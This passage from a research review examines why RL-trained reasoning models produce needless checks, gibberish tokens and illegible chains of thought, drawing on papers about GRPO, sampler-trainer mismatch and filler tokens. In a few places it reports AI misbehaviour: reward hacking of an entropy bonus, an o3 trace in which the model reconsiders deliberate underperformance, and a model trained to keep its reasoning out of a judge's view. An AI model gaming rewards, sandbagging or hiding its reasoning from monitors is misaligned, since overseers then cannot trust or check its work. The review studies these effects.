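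That overlap is large mainly between two uses of the same token in similar contexts, when the model was unsure of both. It includes the factor $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the token's probabilities in the two places. This factor is 0.81 if both probabilities are 0.1 and only 0.01 if both are 0.9. To check the effect of this overlap, Cheng and colleagues left selected tokens out of an update. Leaving out random tokens had no consistent effect on a given token's probability, but the uncertain uses of the same token had been raising it in about 75% of cases.

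These interactions help GRPO avoid reinforcing useless text. When a phrase appears in both correct and wrong rollouts, the correct ones raise its probability and the wrong ones lower it, so the effects cancel. Text more specific to correct rollouts is still reinforced. Training only on correct rollouts mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, while full GRPO shifted the boost towards words that carry the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also sampled continuations with and without particular tokens. Tokens that GRPO had boosted raised the chance of a correct answer more than those it had suppressed, whether they came from correct or wrong rollouts.

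But sharing parameters across contexts can also spread a habit beyond the place where it helps. If writing "wait" often leads the model to catch a mistake in the middle of a calculation, training makes the word more likely there. The same update can also make it more likely after the final answer, where the model is in a similar state, even though there is nothing left to catch and the later "wait" did not contribute to the reward.

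Practical training also differs from the exact gradient. Dividing by length breaks the balance, as the previous section explained, and clipping removes some pushes but not others. Many training systems split a batch at random and update the model after each part, so the rollouts for one question may fall into different updates. If the correct rollout with the phrase is in an early part, the opposing pushes come after the weights have changed and no longer exactly cancel that rollout's push.

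Cheng and colleagues kept each question's rollouts together and balanced correct and wrong rollouts in every update. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary run had collapsed, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These scores support the batching changes but don't show that they remove padding, because the study didn't count useless text. It also found that the gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the rollouts had the same reward. Chance may therefore affect useless text most late in training, when the model gets most questions right.

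### Repeated answers and needless checks

*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that useless text grows inside correct responses. Wei, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only a correct answer and the right format. A program then read each chain of thought sentence by sentence and marked the first point where it could extract the correct answer.

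As accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the model reached the correct answer. The earlier checks may have helped the model find that answer, but the later ones could not improve it because it was already correct.

In one problem, Aya takes a walk that includes a stop at a coffee shop, and the model must give the total time in minutes. Early in training, the model correctly found 3 hours and 24 minutes but gave the final answer as 344. Later it converted the time properly and answered 204. Later still, it answered 204, wrote "Wait, let's ensure all steps are accurate", worked through a verification section, and gave 204 again.

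Wei and colleagues also compared rollouts for the same question, counting how often each rollout's final answer reappeared after its first occurrence. Correct rollouts repeated their answers more than wrong ones did, and a slight difference already existed at the start of training. They argue that the difference grows because GRPO gives the needless continuation the same positive advantage as the reasoning that found the answer.

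They caution that GRPO doesn't necessarily reinforce every token after the answer, and that the effect depends on the extra text being correlated with success. By the formula above, correlation isn't enough. The text has to improve the chance of success at the point where the model writes it, or benefit from one of the other effects.

GRPO's division by length works against this growth, so something else must have outweighed it.

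### Does the repetition cause the success?

Repetition and success could easily be linked without repetition helping. A model that finds a clear route to the answer will often state it early and keep it, which leaves plenty of room to repeat it. A struggling model may change its answer several times, and because the count starts where the final answer first appears, a late change leaves less text in which to repeat it. In both cases, how well the reasoning went affects the amount of repetition, and stopping when the final answer first appeared would have given the same result.

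Checking is different, because the program that marked the checks as needless had the correct answer and the model did not. When the model wrote 344 for Aya's walk, a verification section might well have caught the mistake. Checking is useless after the correct answer, 204, but the model may have trouble distinguishing the two cases.

Suppose a check corrects 20% of wrong first answers and spoils 1% of right ones. If half of the first answers are right, checking raises the chance of success by

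$$0.5 \times 0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.095$$

Training should strongly reinforce checking at this stage, even though half of the checks follow a correct answer. If 95% of first answers are correct later in training, the benefit falls to $0.05 \times 0.20 - 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. Training then barely reinforces checking, but it doesn't discourage it either. These rates are invented, but they show how needless checking could grow as accuracy rises, even if GRPO assigned credit perfectly on average.

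This seems to explain the checking better than the idea that checking merely shared the credit for correct answers. It fits the growth of checking words both before and after the answer and, unlike chance drift, explains why the growth has a direction. It explains bare repetition of the answer less well, because repetition catches no mistakes. The repetition may be a side effect of the checks, since a model that verifies its answer usually states it again at the end.

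A more direct test would be to stop many rollouts just after their first answer, force half to check that answer and half to finish, and compare how often each half ends up correct. Cheng and colleagues used a similar method for single tokens. The comparison should include both right and wrong first answers, because the model must either check or finish without access to the correct answer.

### Training the model to stop

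To reduce the needless text, Wei and colleagues edit rollouts during training. For each question, the policy writes four responses, and the software tries to make a shorter copy of each:

1. Starting from the sentence where the correct answer first appears, it adds the words "Final Answer" and lets the model finish. If the model doesn't give the same answer and end its reasoning, the software tries again one sentence later.
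2. It cuts everything after the first point that works and has the model write a new final response.
3. It keeps the edit if the new response is also correct, and otherwise uses an unedited copy of the original.

An accepted edit scores 1, a correct unedited response 0, and a wrong response −1. If all four unedited responses are correct and all four edits are accepted, each edit has an advantage of +1 and each unedited response −1. A correct but long-winded response then gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in a group split evenly between correct and wrong answers.

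That would also penalise the good reasoning at the start of the original, so the software excludes the part shared with the edited version from the original's update. When the researchers removed this safeguard, the model reasoned less before answering and accuracy eventually fell. They also changed the clip, because the model would rarely have stopped at the edited point by itself, and the ordinary clip would have prevented much of the learning there.

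They applied the method to three Qwen3 models that could already reason, and compared it with ordinary GRPO. The averages over three years of AIME, a graduate-level science test and a coding test were:

| Starting model | Thinking tokens: before → GRPO → editing | Accuracy (%): before → GRPO → editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 → 16,739 → 12,545 | 71.82 → 71.51 → 72.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 → 13,365 → 10,572 | 63.62 → 63.15 → 63.86 |
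| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 → 13,238 → 10,979 | 80.76 → 78.66 → 79.78 |

Editing shortened the models' thinking by 22% to 28%. Accuracy rose slightly for the two smaller models and fell by about a point for the largest. On a selection of AIME problems, most of the reduction came after the correct answer appeared. In one example the researchers chose as an illustration, the original model wrote about 12,200 characters after finding the answer, while the edited model wrote 32.

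The reduction in thinking length is probably somewhat overstated, because Wei and colleagues picked the checkpoint for their own method by its thinking length, while the other methods normally ran for 100 steps. The accuracy comparison is less affected, and it suggests that these models don't need much of the text that follows a correct answer.

The results are weaker evidence about where that text came from. Ordinary GRPO slightly shortened the reasoning of all three models, so the growth seen in the base model didn't carry over to models that already reasoned at length. The method also adds a reward for stopping, in addition to correcting a mistake in assigning credit. That reward would reduce needless checks regardless of whether they had spread by sharing credit, by chance, or because they used to help.

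Some edits also turn a wrong response into a correct one, when the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it. The extra thinking caused the error in those rollouts, and training against it directly improves accuracy.

Stopping a model early without retraining it had less favourable results. Wei and colleagues tested a method called RCPD, which ends the reasoning when the model appears to have finished. On the same tests, excluding the coding one, it shortened the reasoning by 10% to 21% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points. RCPD has no access to the correct answer, so it will sometimes stop after a wrong one that further checking would have fixed. This fits the view that checking is useful as a general habit, even though much of it turns out to be unnecessary.

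*Know When to Stop* (2026) assigns credit to segments of a response, using the answers the model gives along the way to detect where the response drifts. It treats correct and wrong responses alike, because if the model abandons the right answer and later returns to it, the text in between is still useless. The method needs no second model to judge the steps, unlike VPPO, an earlier method that penalises only the text after the first mistake in a wrong response.

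## Random tokens that training reinforces

A person might write repeated answers or needless checks, but an Ethiopic character in the middle of a logic problem is harder to explain because nothing in the sentence leads up to it. One explanation is that gibberish first appears by accident, through random sampling or a numerical error in the software, and training then reinforces it if the rollouts that contain it earn a reward.

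### How a one-in-a-million token gets written

An appendix to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* examines these accidents. Researchers at Zyphra, the company that built ZAYA1-8B, watched the model's output as it appeared and stopped the response around any token that looked like gibberish. They also recorded the three most likely tokens at each position. They stopped responses to collect data, not as a training rule.

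The seven printed examples contain seven different tokens. Three are Chinese characters, two come from the Ethiopic and Canadian Aboriginal scripts, and two are placeholders that normally have no use. The text after each token mostly continues as if the token weren't there.

The model's first choice was nearly always a coherent continuation, most often "the", and its top three choices had a median combined probability of 0.7. But entropy spiked around each odd token, and much of the remaining probability was spread thinly over a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens. If 100,000 of those tokens each had a probability of one in two million, the sampler would have a 5% chance of picking one of them. Zyphra's researchers think each odd token was picked this way, from a great many unlikely options.

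Entropy also tended to be higher in the affected responses before the odd token appeared. The researchers suggest that the problems may have been difficult for the model.

### A rule for spotting gibberish

Zyphra took its detection rule from *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model. The rule flags token $y_t$ if

$$\text{id}(y_t) > 100{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \log p(y_t) < -\log(128{,}256) - 2$$

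The first condition is a rough test of rarity. The software that builds the vocabulary adds common character sequences first, so rare tokens get high ID numbers. The second condition requires the token's probability to be below roughly one in 950,000, about 7.4 times lower than if the model chose uniformly from all 128,256 tokens. Requiring both conditions leaves out common words in surprising places and rare names that the context makes likely.

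Meta's researchers tuned the thresholds to avoid false alarms and discarded any rollout with a flagged token. They found that this worked better than detectors based on probability and position alone. Zyphra's researchers considered the rule a good indicator, but not precise or sensitive enough to decide which rollouts should lose their reward or which tokens to leave out of training. The two companies used different tokenizers and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. The rule also stops flagging an odd token once training has made that token likely.

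Zyphra recommends preventing the accident with min-p sampling, which removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. On the most degraded checkpoint available, the detection rule flagged 19.9% of responses without min-p sampling and 0.1% with a min-p threshold of $10^{-5}$.

That drop confirms that the flagged tokens came from the extreme tail of the distribution, but it can't show whether the checkpoint had also learned to give some odd tokens a high probability. With ZAYA1's larger vocabulary, the rule flags only tokens with a probability below about one in 1.9 million. Min-p removes all of those unless the top token's probability is under about 5%, so the flagged rate had to fall almost to zero. Counting rare tokens regardless of their probability would be a better test.

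### From accident to habit

Meta's researchers found that gibberish decreased early in reinforcement learning because it usually lowered rewards. Later it could increase again when training reinforced successful rollouts that contained it, especially on software engineering tasks. Those tasks involve many rounds of tool use, with up to 131,072 tokens in context. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of being gibberish, a rollout would have a 12% chance of containing some if the model wrote that many tokens, compared with 0.1% if it wrote 1,000.

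Discarding the flagged rollouts stopped the increase. This is the best evidence that training on gibberish makes it more common, though Meta reports it only briefly. The filter discarded failed rollouts as well as successful ones, so it also removed the penalty for gibberish in failures. The increase stopped anyway, which suggests that the rewarded cases had been causing it. Zyphra's researchers also concluded that gibberish tends to reinforce itself through successful responses, but they measured individual responses and didn't track the gibberish through training.

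This conclusion seems to conflict with the earlier result that text with no effect on the answer gets no push on average, but that average poorly predicts what happens to very rare tokens in a real run. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Its expected push is about −0.0000005, before multiplying by the step size. A single appearance in a rollout with an advantage of +1 gives it a push of almost +1, about two million times as large in magnitude. Training rarely has a chance to correct such a token, and when the token does appear, the direction of its push depends largely on luck.

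Random changes to the logits of odd tokens can increase the total amount of gibberish even if the increases and decreases are equal. Suppose two odd tokens each have a probability of one in a million, and training raises the logit of one by 2 and lowers the logit of the other by 2. The first becomes 7.4 times as likely, while the second falls to about 14% of its former probability. Their combined probability nearly quadruples, because the second token could lose at most one in a million, while the first gained more than six times that.

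Unlikely tokens also affect the weights more than likely ones. With the same advantage, a very unlikely token moves its own logit about 100 times as far as a token with a probability of 0.99. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the large gradients of unlikely tokens can suppress learning from likely ones.

*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) links unstable training to about 0.01% of tokens, or one in 10,000. In correct answers, these tokens contribute little to the reasoning but still receive the full reward, and they produce abnormally large updates. Leaving out those updates kept entropy steadier in Qwen base models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and gave an average gain of 7.13% over GRPO and two other methods on six mathematics benchmarks.

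The cancellation between rollouts that Cheng and colleagues described gives common filler some protection from being reinforced. It depends largely on the same token appearing elsewhere in the batch, which a one-in-a-million token seldom does.

Still, one rewarded rollout is unlikely to make a model produce a random token regularly. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to 1% at a single position takes a logit increase of about 9.2, far more than one update would normally produce. The increase has to build up over many updates or spread between contexts through the shared weights. Zyphra's seven different tokens look more like a general shift of probability toward unlikely tokens than a preference for particular ones.

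### Training at high temperature

Training reinforced particular tokens in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the SPAR research programme. The researchers sampled rollouts from their small DeepSeek-R1 imitators at temperatures from 0.9 to 1.5. In some runs they also added an entropy bonus equal to 0.005 times the entropy summed over the whole response.

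In several runs on grade-school problems with a temperature of 1.5 and the bonus, the models wrote more and more odd tokens while their accuracy held steady or improved. When the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no gibberish.

A small increase in temperature can make the sampler pick junk tokens much more often, because the tail of the distribution contains so many of them. Suppose 100,000 junk tokens are each a billion times less likely than the top token at temperature 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The sampler then picks junk about once in 10,000 tokens at temperature 1, once in 85 at 1.3, and once in 11 at 1.5.

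In one example from late in training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to work out how many weeks Carrie must babysit to afford an $800 phone if she trades in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The model correctly subtracted 240 from 800 to get 560, divided by 80, and answered 7. Between these steps it wrote strings of Korean, Thai and Arabic text, emoji and fragments of programming code. In nearly all the examples, the working needed for the answer remained readable amid the gibberish.

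The entropy bonus means these runs don't cleanly test the idea that training reinforces odd tokens by accident. A 300-token response with an average entropy of 1 receives a bonus of 1.5, which exceeds the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Odd tokens probably make the next token harder to predict, so they may have increased the bonus. To the extent that they did, this is reward hacking, much like the junk that models wrote when a reversed KL penalty rewarded them for diverging from the reference model.

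A second set of runs avoids this problem. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and more varied dataset, with no entropy bonus. The model eventually produced gibberish even when they sampled it at temperature 1. One problem asked how many walnut trees a park would have if it started with four and workers planted six more. The model correctly answered 10, but wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number" and put "centerX" in front of "calculation". Most of the odd tokens replaced filler words, such as those that open sentences.

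This is strong evidence of a learned habit. The researchers suspect that the model first adapted to the high temperature by sharpening its predictions, which would make junk less likely when they sampled it at temperature 1. Odd tokens appeared anyway, so the model had probably learned to give some of them high probability.

The researchers did not know why gibberish appeared without the bonus in the Big-Math run, when it had seemed to appear only with the bonus in the grade-school runs. One possible reason is that the Big-Math run trained for longer. At the project's usual 128 questions per step, the grade-school run that produced Carrie's problem would have used about 30,000 questions, less than half as many as the Big-Math run.

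The same odd tokens also appeared in grade-school runs with different random seeds. The most common included "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and "-ves", along with two Chinese strings. If the tokens had emerged by chance alone, they should have differed between runs. Something the runs shared, such as the starting model or the training problems, must have made these tokens more likely to emerge. The researchers suggest checking how likely the tokens were before training. If they were already much more likely than other unlikely tokens, high-temperature sampling would produce them first in every run.

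These experiments show that sampling noise can become a habit, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in large reasoning models. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small sets of added weights. They describe the high temperature as somewhat unrealistic and note that GRPO doesn't normally use an entropy bonus. The high temperature degraded the final answers as well as the chain of thought.

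### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common by design, but software can also do this unintentionally. Reinforcement learning usually uses an inference engine such as vLLM to generate rollouts quickly and a separate training engine such as Megatron to compute the gradients. The two engines use the same weights but can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the rollouts then come from a slightly different policy, though they seem to come from the current one.

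Part of the difference is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Inference engines also save time by storing some intermediate values less precisely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, modelled the combined effect as an error of at most $\epsilon$ in each logit, and showed that the two log-probabilities of a token can then differ by no more than about

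$$2\epsilon(1-p)$$

If logits are off by up to 0.01, the log-probability of a token with $p = 0.99$ can be off by 0.0002, while that of a very rare token can be off by 0.02. The inference engine is also more likely to sample a token when it overestimates the token's probability, so the rare tokens that reach the trainer tend to be ones whose probability it overestimated.

This can break the balance that normally gives neutral text no push. Let $q$ be the token's probability in the inference engine and $p$ its probability in the training engine. Suppose the chance of success is $s$ whether or not the model writes the token, and $b$ is the baseline. Without a correction for the mismatch, the expected push is

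$$q(1-p)(s-b) - (1-q)p(s-b) = (q-p)(s-b)$$

If the inference engine gives a useless token too high a probability, training therefore reinforces that token where the reasoning is going better than average and suppresses it where the reasoning is going worse.

Rounding errors are probably too small for this to matter much. If the engine overrates a one-in-a-million token by 2%, $q-p$ is only 0.00000002. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports much larger gaps at isolated positions. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as little as 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001 on average. If the chance of success at such a position is 0.3 above the baseline, the expected push is about 0.12. That is 13 times the push on the previous section's example of a phrase that raised the chance of success by ten points.

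Under Li and colleagues' bound, a gap of that size requires a logit error of at least 1.8, so the cause must be something larger than ordinary rounding. One known cause affects mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, or experts. ZAYA1-8B uses one of 16 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to one expert during sampling and another during training, and the two experts can give very different results. Zyphra's remedy, router replay, makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of expert. Router replay and higher precision for selected operations together brought the correlation between the sampler's and trainer's token probabilities above 0.9996.

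Any filter on the sampler can create its own mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. If min-p removes tokens only during sampling, the trainer still assigns them some probability. Zyphra therefore recommends giving the trainer the set of tokens that the filter removed.

### Runs that break down

Zyphra uses "gibberish" only for episodes from which the model recovers. The isolated gaps in *LongCat-Next* had a worse effect, because errors after the anomalous token spread through the rest of the response. Larger gaps between the engines coincided with surging gradients and rising entropy, and the reward eventually declined as the policy itself deteriorated.

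*Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning for a trillion-parameter model, reports a different pattern, in which entropy dropped to zero in unstable runs as the mismatch between the engines exploded and the reward collapsed. Methods that strongly amplified unlikely tokens learned faster but made the mismatch much worse. A collapse with zero entropy is more likely to produce loops or fixed phrases than the word salad expected when entropy rises.

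The mismatch could cause these breakdowns or merely accompany them. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested this most directly, using a baseline inference engine built to match the training engine exactly. The paper concluded that the mismatch alone can be a significant factor in triggering collapse.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with noisy gradients and changes in the model during training, so it is not a fixed numerical error. The researchers had found that a surge in average response length was a reliable early warning, so they lowered the learning rate when one occurred. This kept the mismatch down and gave better peak performance than a standard correction for it.

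These findings are compatible. A small mismatch between the engines can disturb the updates, and the policy may then write more unlikely tokens, for which the engines' probabilities can differ more. Smaller updates would slow this cycle even if the mismatch started it.

The usual way to correct the updates is to multiply each token's update by $p/q$, which would cut the weight of the anomalous token in *LongCat-Next* to one fortieth. This doesn't correct for the text before each token, so later tokens still receive updates in a context that the trainer would rarely have produced. Some methods instead calculate one correction for the whole response, but averaging can hide a single extreme token. In a response of 1,000 tokens that otherwise match, a ratio of one fortieth changes the geometric mean by less than 0.4%. The *LongCat-Next* developers therefore filter individual tokens.

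Li and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens from both sampling and training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, using a method similar to GRPO. Without a correction, the gap between the sampling and training engines grew rapidly early on and training collapsed. Limiting the correction weights left a persistent mismatch, but removing every token less than about 0.0000023 times as likely as the most likely one kept training stable. Combining this filter with another correction raised the best score on AIME 2025 by 26.55% over the uncorrected run's peak. The experiment shows that unlikely tokens can destabilise training, but it doesn't show how much gibberish the model wrote, because the researchers measured scores and probabilities rather than text.

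Removing too much of the tail also removes some unlikely tokens that begin useful new lines of reasoning. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026), rare tokens help a policy keep exploring, but those that appear where the model was confident in a different token are among the main causes of instability. Li and colleagues set their threshold low enough to keep nearly every plausible word, and they warn that a threshold of 1% could remove valid reasoning.

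## Does the meaningless text help the model reason?

A token can help a model in ways that don't depend on what the token means to a reader. Removing strange tokens from a model's reasoning may therefore hurt its performance, though it does no harm if the model wasn't using them.

### How text without meaning could help

A model generates each token in a separate run through its layers. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore treats the reasoning tokens as the saved state of a computation, carried from one run to the next. A word's role in that computation needn't match its English meaning, so a word that looks out of place could stand for an intermediate result.

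A token can also give the model room to compute, even if the token is only a dot. At every position, the model calculates internal values that it can use at later positions, so 100 dots before the answer give it 100 extra places to work out parts of the problem. Researchers call these dots filler tokens.

Much of the gibberish described so far could help only in the second way. To store a result in a token, the model has to choose the token based on that result. ZAYA1's stray characters came from random sampling, so they can't record anything the model had worked out. A loop of the same word is predictable, so it stores almost nothing either.

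*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) suggests another possible benefit, context refresh. A person who is stuck on a problem may go for a walk and come back with a new approach. A model can't leave its chain of thought, but it could fill it with nonsense until the old line of thought is 100 or 1,000 tokens back. In 1a3orn's example, o3 keeps reconsidering whether it has deliberately underperformed. It repeats words such as "vantage" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the task.

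In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly compares a model's reasoning to mumbling to jog your memory. In his view, the words hardly matter as long as they make a good answer easier to retrieve.

Transcripts are weak evidence for context refresh, because the text after a loop is more sensible than the loop whether the repetition helped the model escape or only delayed it. The old reasoning also stays in the context, where the model can still read it. A participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* described a trace that repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, which is a very inefficient use of 196 words even if the repetition helped.

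### Dots in place of reasoning

The evidence for extra computation is much better. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models on a task called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Among 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three work, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

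A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. Dots allow a shortcut:

1. At each dot, the model adds up one pair of strings. There are only 66 pairs.
2. In the next layer, it checks whether any third string would bring that pair's sum to zero.
3. At the answer, it looks back over the dots for a match.

No pair depends on the result of another, so the model can work on all of them at once.

Pfau and colleagues used a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. With 12 strings, it got every test problem right when there were dots before the answer. When it had to answer immediately, it got 66% right, which is close to chance, even though that version had trained for five times as many steps. In a second task, matching pairs of disguised strings, the best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with written reasoning.

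They also checked that the model was using the dots. They froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original dots.

The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written reasoning that showed it what to calculate. Half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had written reasoning that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than when models answered immediately. Models also didn't learn to use dots from written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results.

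An outcome reward doesn't show a model what to calculate at each filler token, and ordinary reasoning mostly consists of steps that depend on one another. Both facts make it less likely that reinforcement learning would teach a model to compute in meaningless text. Filler gave no benefit to the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

In theory, the number of layers also limits how many steps can depend on one another when a model uses dots, however many dots there are. A model that writes an intermediate result can feed it back in at the first layer and build on it, but fixed dots don't allow this. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves an extreme case for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In a simplified type of transformer, the written reasoning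 needs to grow only in proportion to the string's length, while the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

Dots sometimes appear in the reasoning of large models. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology noted that GPT-5 transcripts from METR, which evaluates AI models, contained many blocks of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long. If the length never varies, it can't store a result. But the number of dots didn't store anything in the 3SUM task either, so a constant length doesn't settle whether GPT-5 was using the dots.

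### Illegible reasoning in 14 models

Jose looked for signs that models use the illegible text they write for themselves. He tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and collected at least 198 responses from each. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1.

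To measure changes within a response, he divided the chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and scored each for illegibility. A score of 1 meant ordinary prose, 3 meant somewhat condensed text, and anything above 5 meant text that was hard to follow. In one R1 response about the products of a chemical reaction, the first chunk scored 1 and began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out". The last chunk scored 8, and the answer appeared among unrelated words and fragments of other languages.

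Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then returned to legible text for the final answer. The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the R1 imitators. R1's own score is unreliable because of the hosting problem described earlier, and other researchers dispute how typical Jose's samples are. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used as the starting point for training R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced illegible text. Larger models were about as legible as smaller ones.

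Chains of thought usually began legibly and became less legible over time. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for the greater length of those chains. This could mean that models use illegible text when a problem demands more of them, or that their writing breaks down when a problem is too hard for them.

Jose ran a truncation test on QwQ to separate these possibilities. He cut each chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the legible part to another copy of the model, and made it answer without further reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell by 53%, while Jose's summary reports 36% more incorrect answers.

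Both figures can describe the same result if they are relative changes. Accuracy would then have fallen from about 40% to 19%, and wrong answers would have risen from about 60% to 81%. The 40% is inferred, but it is close to R1's accuracy on the same code. If the 36% means percentage points instead, accuracy fell from about 68% to 32%, which is also a large loss.

Jose then sampled 100 QwQ responses to each question and compared legibility with correctness among responses to the same question. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. At that strength, legibility accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness.

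Jose concludes that the illegible text is of some use to the model but no better than ordinary language. He suggests that producing the tokens may give the model more passes through its layers, where the useful reasoning happens. He calls this vestigial reasoning, but text that helps in this way is closer to filler tokens than to the leftover habits Biddulph describes.

The near-zero correlation is good evidence against a private language that works much better than English, but weaker evidence against a small benefit. Responses that are going badly often run longer, and longer reasoning tends to be less legible. Illegible responses would then be wrong more often even if the illegible text helped a little, and the two effects could cancel out.

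### Why cutting useless text can hurt

The truncation test doesn't show that QwQ needed the gibberish, because it deleted everything after the text first became illegible, including any clear reasoning that came later. In the R1 example, the answer appeared in the least legible chunk. Cutting a legible chain of thought at the same point would also lower accuracy if the model hadn't finished solving the problem.

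Removing reasoning text more selectively can do much less harm. Quanta Magazine describes research on open reasoning models by Weiyan Shi and others at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. They found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps had little causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps barely reduced performance.

Deleting text also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. In training, QwQ answered after ending its own reasoning, so it had little training in answering from reasoning that someone else had cut off. Jose expected this to reduce performance somewhat, and he mentions earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning reduced performance by about 3% to 4%. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, he accepts that this effect is hard to separate from a real benefit of the odd tokens.

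*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) shows how an empty passage can matter to a model. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B on prompts with two grade-school math problems. The model had to write reasoning for the first problem, then for the second, and was rewarded for solving the second. An LLM judge reduced the reward if the first passage contained anything relevant to the second problem.

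The model filled the first passage with empty text and solved 96.5% of the second problems. Deleting that passage lowered accuracy to 94.4%, while replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy. Accuracy therefore depended on having something in that position, but not on what it was. A deletion test alone would have suggested that the passage contained useful reasoning.

This explanation probably doesn't account for all of QwQ's much larger loss. But along with the lost reasoning and the early stop, it means the truncation figure could be large even if none of the gibberish was useful.

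### Filler tokens in large models

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether large models benefit from filler without special training. They gave 13 models arithmetic problems and told them to answer without reasoning. In some runs they inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. The prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

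| Model | Multi-step arithmetic: no filler → filler | Four-digit multiplication: no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The same numbers appeared with every question, so they carried no information about the answer. Some models clearly do better with irrelevant text than with none, unlike the commercial models that researchers tested a few years earlier.

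The largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, including in about 90% of responses with filler. The researchers discarded those responses, which may have left mostly easier problems. They could prevent Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by writing the start of its answer themselves.

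Filler also helped Opus 4.5 with a calculation that it didn't write down. The researchers told it to multiply two numbers but to output "N/A" if the product was odd. It output "N/A" for 44.5% of the odd products with filler, compared with 33.5% without, and its accuracy on the other problems didn't fall.

Extra computation only partly explains these gains, because the kind of filler matters. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples, but better when it had ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% without filler but close to zero after a list of animals, which made it abandon the short answer format and write at length. Irrelevant text can therefore push a model from one pattern into another, as context refresh requires, but here the new pattern was much worse.

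In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler positions in Qwen3-235B to the question and all other earlier text. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without the block and to 60.7% with it. The model can't have worked on the question at positions that had no access to it, so most of this gain must have another cause. The researchers suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the change in token positions matters.

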